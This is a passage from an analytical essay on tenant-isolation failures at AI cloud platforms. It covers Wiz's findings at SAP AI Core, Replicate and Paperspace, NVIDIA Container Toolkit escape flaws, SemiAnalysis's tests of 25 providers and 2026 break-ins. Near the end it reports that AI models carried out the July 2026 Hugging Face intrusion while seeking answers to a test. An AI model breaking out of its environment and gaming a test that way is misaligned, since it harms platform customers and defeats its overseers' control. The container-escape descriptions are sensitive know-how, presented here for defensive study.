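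The file shares would still have been open, and a stranger being able to read and edit a company's training data is more than a minor incident. Wiz's more optimistic estimate would hold only if SAP had also secured the shares.

In Schuman's *SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI* (2024), Jeff Pollard of Forrester said that better configuration and microsegmentation would have prevented the problem. Microsegmentation divides a network into small zones and checks the traffic between them. It would have helped at SAP if the checks had run outside the customer's pod. Istio already provided fine-grained control over each pod's traffic, but it failed because a job could exempt itself.

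Customers could also have reduced their own exposure by using keys that gave access only to the storage a training job needed. A thief could do much less with such a key than with one for a whole cloud account.

### SAP's fixes and response

Wiz reported its findings on January 25, 2024, and SAP replied two days later with a case number. On February 16, SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the relevant secrets. On February 28, the researchers bypassed that fix using two new vulnerabilities. On May 15, SAP deployed fixes for all the reported vulnerabilities, and Wiz published its findings two months later.

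Wiz does not identify the flaw that SAP fixed first or the two that bypassed the fix. All three were probably in the network filter, since all the other findings depended on it. If so, the episode is good evidence for defence in depth, because SAP knew exactly where the weakness was and had three weeks to repair it, yet the researchers still got through the filter.

SAP took 111 days to complete the full repair, compared with one day at Replicate. The comparison is a little unfair because SAP had several services to secure and Replicate had only one shared connection. Even so, 11 weeks passed between the report of the bypass and the final fixes, and Wiz mentions no temporary protection during that time in its timeline.

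SAP said it had fixed all the problems before Wiz published, according to Schuman, and it acknowledged the researchers' reports on its website. In an interview for TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Hillai Ben-Sasson of Wiz praised all three AI providers in the research project for handling the reports professionally.

SAP made the repairs in its own cloud, so customers had nothing to install. Onapsis' *Vulnerabilities Affecting SAP AI Services* says the flaws did not require an SAP Security Note, the company's usual notice about a vulnerability. A notice was unnecessary if its only purpose is to tell customers what to update, but customers had also given AI Core keys to other companies' clouds and might have wanted to replace them as a precaution. Wiz says no customer data was compromised, though it does not explain how anyone established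 that.

SAP now says in *Is My Data Shared with Others?*, a lesson for customers, that workloads run in sandboxed environments and cannot reach other tenants' resources, and that it enforces this separation in both the infrastructure and the environment where the code runs. If these two levels of enforcement are independent, they would address the main weakness Wiz found. A PEACH reviewer would ask whether internal services now authenticate their callers and whether a customer's job can still influence the controls around it.

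### How much to blame Kubernetes and AI

Wiz also criticises Kubernetes as a foundation for services that many customers share. A provider needs to separate the control plane from the data plane, the machines that run customers' work. Wiz argues that Kubernetes weakens this separation because the two can connect through APIs, identities, shared computing resources and networks separated only by software.

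The attacks on AI providers used several of these connections: a machine's identity at Hugging Face, a shared network at Replicate, and a network at SAP that also held the tool for managing the cluster. These arrangements are normal in a cluster that one company runs for itself, where the people who write the programs generally work for that company, but they become dangerous when strangers supply the programs.

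SAP could have avoided these mistakes without leaving Kubernetes, however, by securing the Helm server and the file shares. The admission controller that blocked the researchers' first attempts is itself a Kubernetes feature. The three model hubs that Gu and colleagues tested also used Kubernetes, and their network isolation held. Wiz's criticism is more convincing as a warning about how many connections a provider has to find and close. A provider could avoid much of that work by running customers' jobs in a separate cluster with no management tools or shared credentials, but it would then have to maintain a second system.

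Observers also disagreed about the role of AI. Wiz calls the ability to run malicious models and training procedures the root cause. Pollard told Schuman that these were mostly configuration and infrastructure problems, which could endanger data in any cloud service. Vaibhav Malik of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare said that AI may not have caused the flaws directly, but that running customers' code for training creates a difficult isolation problem and that companies often adopt AI faster than they secure it.

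Pollard is right about the flaws themselves. An open file share or an unauthenticated management server is an ordinary mistake, and Wiz had found similar ones in IBM's database service. But AI Core made those mistakes easier to reach, because any customer who could submit a training job could already run their own code. In CosmosEscape, the researchers had to defeat a set of restrictions before they could do that.

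## The NVIDIA container flaws and Wiz's advice to hosts of AI models

### A helper program on the host

Wiz's researchers bypassed the containers in their attacks on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP without breaking out of them. During that work, they noticed that AI providers tend to run customers' models as containers on shared machines, where several customers use the same GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. According to Wiz, they first wanted to know whether a shared GPU could leak one customer's models or prompts to another, but set that question aside when they found an easier target in the software that connects containers to the GPU.

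Providers install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit on the host, where it gives each new container access to the GPU and the drivers it needs. Wiz calls it the industry standard for this job, and many AI platforms and ready-made virtual machine images include it. NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs it automatically across Kubernetes clusters. AI clouds that are otherwise very different may all depend on the toolkit, so a flaw in it exposes each of them until the provider installs the update.

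The toolkit also runs on the host with high privileges, and it handles files from the customer's image before the container's usual restrictions take effect. Wiz doesn't describe the toolkit as an interface, but it is one by the PEACH definition, because the customer controls some of its input. It is easy to overlook when listing interfaces because customers don't see it.

### The 2024 and 2025 flaws

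Wiz reported the first flaw, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on September 1, 2024. The toolkit checked the locations of the files it would attach to a container, then attached them one at a time. Each attachment could change what was at the next location, so a location that had passed the check could lead out of the container by the time the toolkit used it. In its later technical account, Wiz shows how a specially built image used this gap to make the host's whole file system visible inside the container.

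The files were read-only, but they included the sockets that programs use to send commands to the host's container software, and these sockets work even on a read-only file system. The researchers used them to start a new container with full privileges and took over the machine.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* gives the flaw's severity as 9 out of 10. NVIDIA released a fix on September 26, 2024, but its security team found that the fix was incomplete, as Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also reported. Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit completed the fix. Wiz withheld the technical details for about five months, according to SC Media.

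The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was much easier to exploit. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small program on the host with administrator rights. This program inherited settings from the customer's image, including one that can make a program load extra code before it does anything else. An attacker could put the setting and the code in the image, and the host would run the code as administrator. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* shows that the file defining such an image needs only three lines.

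Wiz submitted the flaw on May 17, 2025, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 in its catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-23266* (2025).

Wiz cites PEACH in its reports on both flaws, but only for the rule that designers should "assume a vulnerability" and keep at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. The reports don't mention the five hardening factors. They also state the rule more strictly than the framework does, since the framework allows a container around a simple interface. The difference hardly matters to a company that hosts AI models, because its upload interfaces are rarely simple.

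But it matters where the provider puts the virtual machine. If each customer has a separate one, the toolkit runs inside it, and a customer who escapes from a container is still in a machine that holds only their own work. If several customers' containers share a virtual machine, a customer who escapes can reach all of them.

### The same escape at three providers

Before the 2024 flaw was public, Wiz's researchers tried it on cloud providers. They compromised more than ten, according to a third-party summary of Ben-Sasson and Riancho's 2025 conference talk. The talk compared Replicate, Microsoft's Azure Container Instances and Paperspace, an AI service owned by the cloud company DigitalOcean.

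Paperspace did worst. In the slides for their other 2025 talk, Ben-Sasson and Riancho trace the attack from a malicious container to the node, where they found Kubernetes credentials that let them list more than 700 machines. The credentials also gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models. The secret they retrieved in the slides belonged to a container under Riancho's name, so they seem to have demonstrated the access using their own account.

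At Replicate, the node's files contained the password to a central Redis server. Replicate had hardened the path to its shared queue after the researchers' earlier attack, but one server still held many customers' requests. With the password, an attacker could again read customers' prompts and predictions and interfere with them. The slides show no access to customers' stored secrets or source code.

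The Azure result is less clear. In their abstract for *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), Ben-Sasson and Riancho list a minor impact, a case of lateral movement that alerted the defenders, and a complete takeover, without saying which provider had which. The third-party summary says there was no cross-tenant access at Azure, while Replicate had limited exposure and detected the attack. This fits the slides, which show lateral movement at Replicate and credentials for a whole cluster at Paperspace, so the minor impact would be Azure's.

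A later abstract for the talk, SecTor's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), attributes the differences to the providers' architecture and security practices. This is persuasive, since the flaw and the attackers were the same each time. At both Paperspace and Replicate, the damage depended on what the researchers found on the node and how much access it gave them, which PEACH covers under hygiene and privilege. However, the three cases were chosen from more than ten for their contrast, so they can't show what is typical.

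Azure's good result didn't last either. Black Hat's *Lost in Normalization* (2026) describes how researchers completely broke the isolation between tenants in the GPU version of Azure Container Instances, starting from one isolated container. They obtained the source code of a sensitive internal component because a misconfiguration had exposed its image. They found two new flaws in the code and used them to steal credentials for other tenants' private image registries. They also gained permission to change images in a production registry that the service itself used. Microsoft retired the service soon after the disclosure.

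fwd:cloudsec's *Push-Pull-Pwn* (2026) connects the Azure attack to Wiz's researchers. In his own abstract for that talk, Ben-Sasson (2026) argues that shared registries form a bridge between environments that are otherwise isolated, and he counts Hugging Face, SAP, IBM and Alibaba among his cases. Azure's layers had contained an escape that gave the researchers far more at the other two providers, and then a registry and an internal component let the same team past them. An earlier flaw in Azure Container Instances, which Palo Alto Networks' research team described in Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape*, had also let one customer take over others' containers.

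### Wiz's advice and what it costs

Wiz gave general advice based on this work in a series of conference talks, beginning with *Isolation or Hallucination* (2024) at Black Hat in Las Vegas. It advised providers to treat models as untrusted code, control where the models they run come from, and keep the underlying software up to date. It also advised them not to rely on containers alone. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told TechTarget that containers are prone to misconfiguration as well as new flaws. In its 2025 slides, Wiz recommends virtualization and "safe container technologies" such as gVisor for stronger isolation.

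gVisor is Google's sandbox for containers. It handles most of a program's requests to the operating system itself, so that few of them reach the host's kernel. But Wiz had confirmed that the 2024 flaw affected gVisor too. The toolkit attached the host's files from outside the sandbox, so a barrier between the customer's program and the kernel was in the wrong place to stop it. The last step of the attack needed changes to work on some versions of Linux, which is a modest advantage. On this evidence a virtual machine for each customer is the safer choice for GPU work.

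Giving each customer a separate machine is also more expensive. Sharing a GPU lets a provider fill it with many small jobs, and customers who send a model a few requests an hour don't need a whole chip. Separate machines therefore add little cost for a company that rents out entire servers, but a lot for a platform with thousands of rarely used models. CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, says that every node in its Kubernetes service has a single tenant. A hub that offers free demos could hardly afford to do the same.

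Wiz's caution about over-isolation applies here, because some models are much less sensitive than others. A sensible compromise would be to let demos of public models share machines and to keep private models elsewhere. But the risk of sharing depends on what else an intruder could reach from the machine. Although a public demo contains nothing worth stealing, running it on a shared node puts every customer at risk if that node holds credentials for the whole cluster, as at Paperspace.

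Customers can't inspect any of this, but Wiz recommends that they ask about it. For a hosted model, the useful questions are whether other customers' code runs on the same machine, what separates that code from their own, and what an intruder could access with the credentials on that machine.

### What Wiz says it reached, and what it sells

Wiz wrote in its reports on Replicate and SAP that no customer data was compromised. Yet Hillai Ben-Sasson told TechTarget in 2024 that "we accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", such as models, datasets and code. Both statements can be true only if "compromised" means that someone misused or leaked the data, or if "accessed" means only that the researchers could have opened the data.

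The published evidence favours the weaker sense of "accessed". At SAP the researchers listed many customers' folders, and at Hugging Face they could have downloaded other customers' images, but they ran their most intrusive tests on their own accounts. In the abstract for their RSA security conference talk, *The Problem with AI Cloud*, Ben-Sasson and Tzadik say that attackers "can compromise" millions of artifacts, which means only that the attack was possible. A customer could still reasonably object to the reassuring version, since a stranger who lists a company's folders learns something about it.

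Wiz has a commercial interest in how serious these risks seem. It sells cloud security products, and its reports on the NVIDIA flaws include instructions for using those products to find vulnerable machines. Hugging Face became a Wiz customer. Google, which owns Wiz, competes with several of the companies in the reports through Vertex AI, which Unit 42 lists among the major platforms that offer AI models. Google also makes gVisor, though Wiz published the finding that gVisor was affected.

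These interests give little reason to doubt the flaws, which NVIDIA confirmed and fixed, but more reason to be careful with Wiz's emphasis. Wiz headlined its 2024 report with the claim that the flaw affects "over 35% of cloud environments", but many companies that use the toolkit run only their own containers on it, and the danger to tenants arises where outsiders supply the image.

### Tests of 25 AI clouds

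In August 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI hardware), published outside evidence on Wiz's advice. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July. The tests used only flaws and configuration mistakes that were already public.

Testers could still exploit the 2025 NVIDIA flaw at several providers about a year after the fix. They escaped from their container, gained administrator access to the virtual machine that ran it, and stopped there. Nanos and colleagues present this as an example of layered security. It supports Wiz's rule, because the attack that got the testers out of the container gave them no way out of the virtual machine. They didn't look for another way out, so the test doesn't show how well the virtual machine would have contained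 a further attack.

They are stricter than Wiz about virtual machines. They consider it a bad design to separate tenants on shared hardware with only a virtual machine, though less serious than using only a container, and they report breaking out of both during their tests. Wiz's standard of "at least one strong barrier" would allow a virtual machine alone, but the fuller PEACH rule would also require it to be well hardened.

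The most serious case combined several ordinary mistakes. The provider used vCluster to give each customer a virtual Kubernetes cluster, but in a mode where customers share nodes and parts of the control plane. Much of the software was more than two years old, the network rules did not properly block traffic between tenants, and the program that manages containers on each node was reachable from the internet. The testers took an afternoon to build an attack that let one of their accounts run code in another.

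Another tenant there was a company that sold the public access to AI models. An intruder could have read its users' prompts and changed the answers. Many programmers now let AI agents carry out a model's commands without checking them, so a false answer could have run an attacker's code on a programmer's computer. The provider fixed the problems after several months of reminders.

vCluster replied that its documentation already recommends private nodes for strong isolation, and that the more useful question is why providers choose shared ones. It points to the speed at which they are adding GPUs. The company has an obvious interest in blaming the configuration, but SemiAnalysis also found that the provider had ignored the documentation.

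Independent work on Kubernetes supports the criticism of shared clusters. The German security firm ERNW (2026) demonstrated attacks that can break the separation between namespaces, the named divisions of a cluster. The attacks went through Kubeflow, Traefik and Istio (the tool SAP had relied on), and one gave the researchers administrator rights over the whole cluster.

Virtual machines would not have prevented several other faults that SemiAnalysis found. One provider gave each customer a monitoring dashboard that was supposed to show only that customer's machines. However, the key behind the dashboard gave access to every tenant's measurements and logs, including those of banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. This breaks the PEACH hygiene rules on secrets and logs, and even physically separating the customers' workloads would not have prevented it.

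Other faults were in InfiniBand, a fast network that links the servers in an AI cluster. Providers use partition keys to decide which servers can see each other. One provider had created a new partition for its customer but left the default partition active, so the testers could see 532 names and endpoints, some of which belonged to other customers.

Even a customer who rents a whole server may not be fully isolated from other tenants. Many AI servers contain a BlueField card, a small computer from NVIDIA that can enforce the network rules between tenants. In its default mode, the card treats the server's administrator as trusted, but on a rented server the administrator is often the customer the rules are meant to restrict. Changes to the card can also survive when the provider wipes the server for the next customer. SemiAnalysis had checked only a handful of providers for this and found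 at least one exposed host.

In *Too Close to the Metal*, Katchinskiy and Kadkoda similarly report reaching the InfiniBand network, shared storage and the controller that manages a server's hardware from servers they had rented in the normal way. These results are a good reason to apply the PEACH rules on connectivity and authentication even to tenants on separate hardware.

SemiAnalysis describes its findings as individual cases, so they don't show how common each fault is. It also sells research on this market. But it told the providers how to reproduce what it found, and it says it either received written confirmation of each fix or checked the fix itself.

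### Break-ins at AI platforms

Some of the break-ins of 2026 began with stolen credentials, and others were isolation failures, including the July attack on Hugging Face, which spread from one machine to several clusters. OpenAI has since said that its own models carried out the attack while looking for the answers to a test. Nanos and colleagues point out that Hugging Face had no admission policy there to reject containers with full privileges or access to the host's files, a kind of check that SAP already had in 2024.

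Most of the attacks of October 2026 look different from the failures at Hugging Face and SAP. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (2026), Read and McCarthy of Wiz count nine platforms that disclosed incidents that month, and updates in early November added three more. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI traced their incidents to access to credentials. Warp suspected an outside supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. Railway's preliminary explanation, that the intruder gained higher privileges in its build infrastructure, is the closest to the Hugging Face and SAP failures, but there is still too little detail to classify the incident.

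The intruders were looking for keys that customers had stored on the platforms, especially keys to paid AI models. Read and McCarthy followed two stolen company keys. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft, then checked them with 14 to 120 calls a day. After four days, the thieves began using one key heavily, making about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours before it stopped working.

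A virtual machine around each customer's code would not have stopped an intruder who logged in with an administrator's password. PEACH doesn't address how such a password gets stolen, but it does address how much the thief can access with it. If a platform encrypts each customer's keys separately and no single credential can decrypt them all, one theft exposes fewer customers. This protection is limited because a platform that runs customers' programs must be able to give those programs their keys, and an intruder with enough control can request the keys in the same way.

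Customers can limit the damage by replacing keys quickly. The owner of the heavily used key could have avoided nearly all the unauthorized calls by replacing it within four days of the theft, if the platform had noticed the break-in and warned the owner by then.
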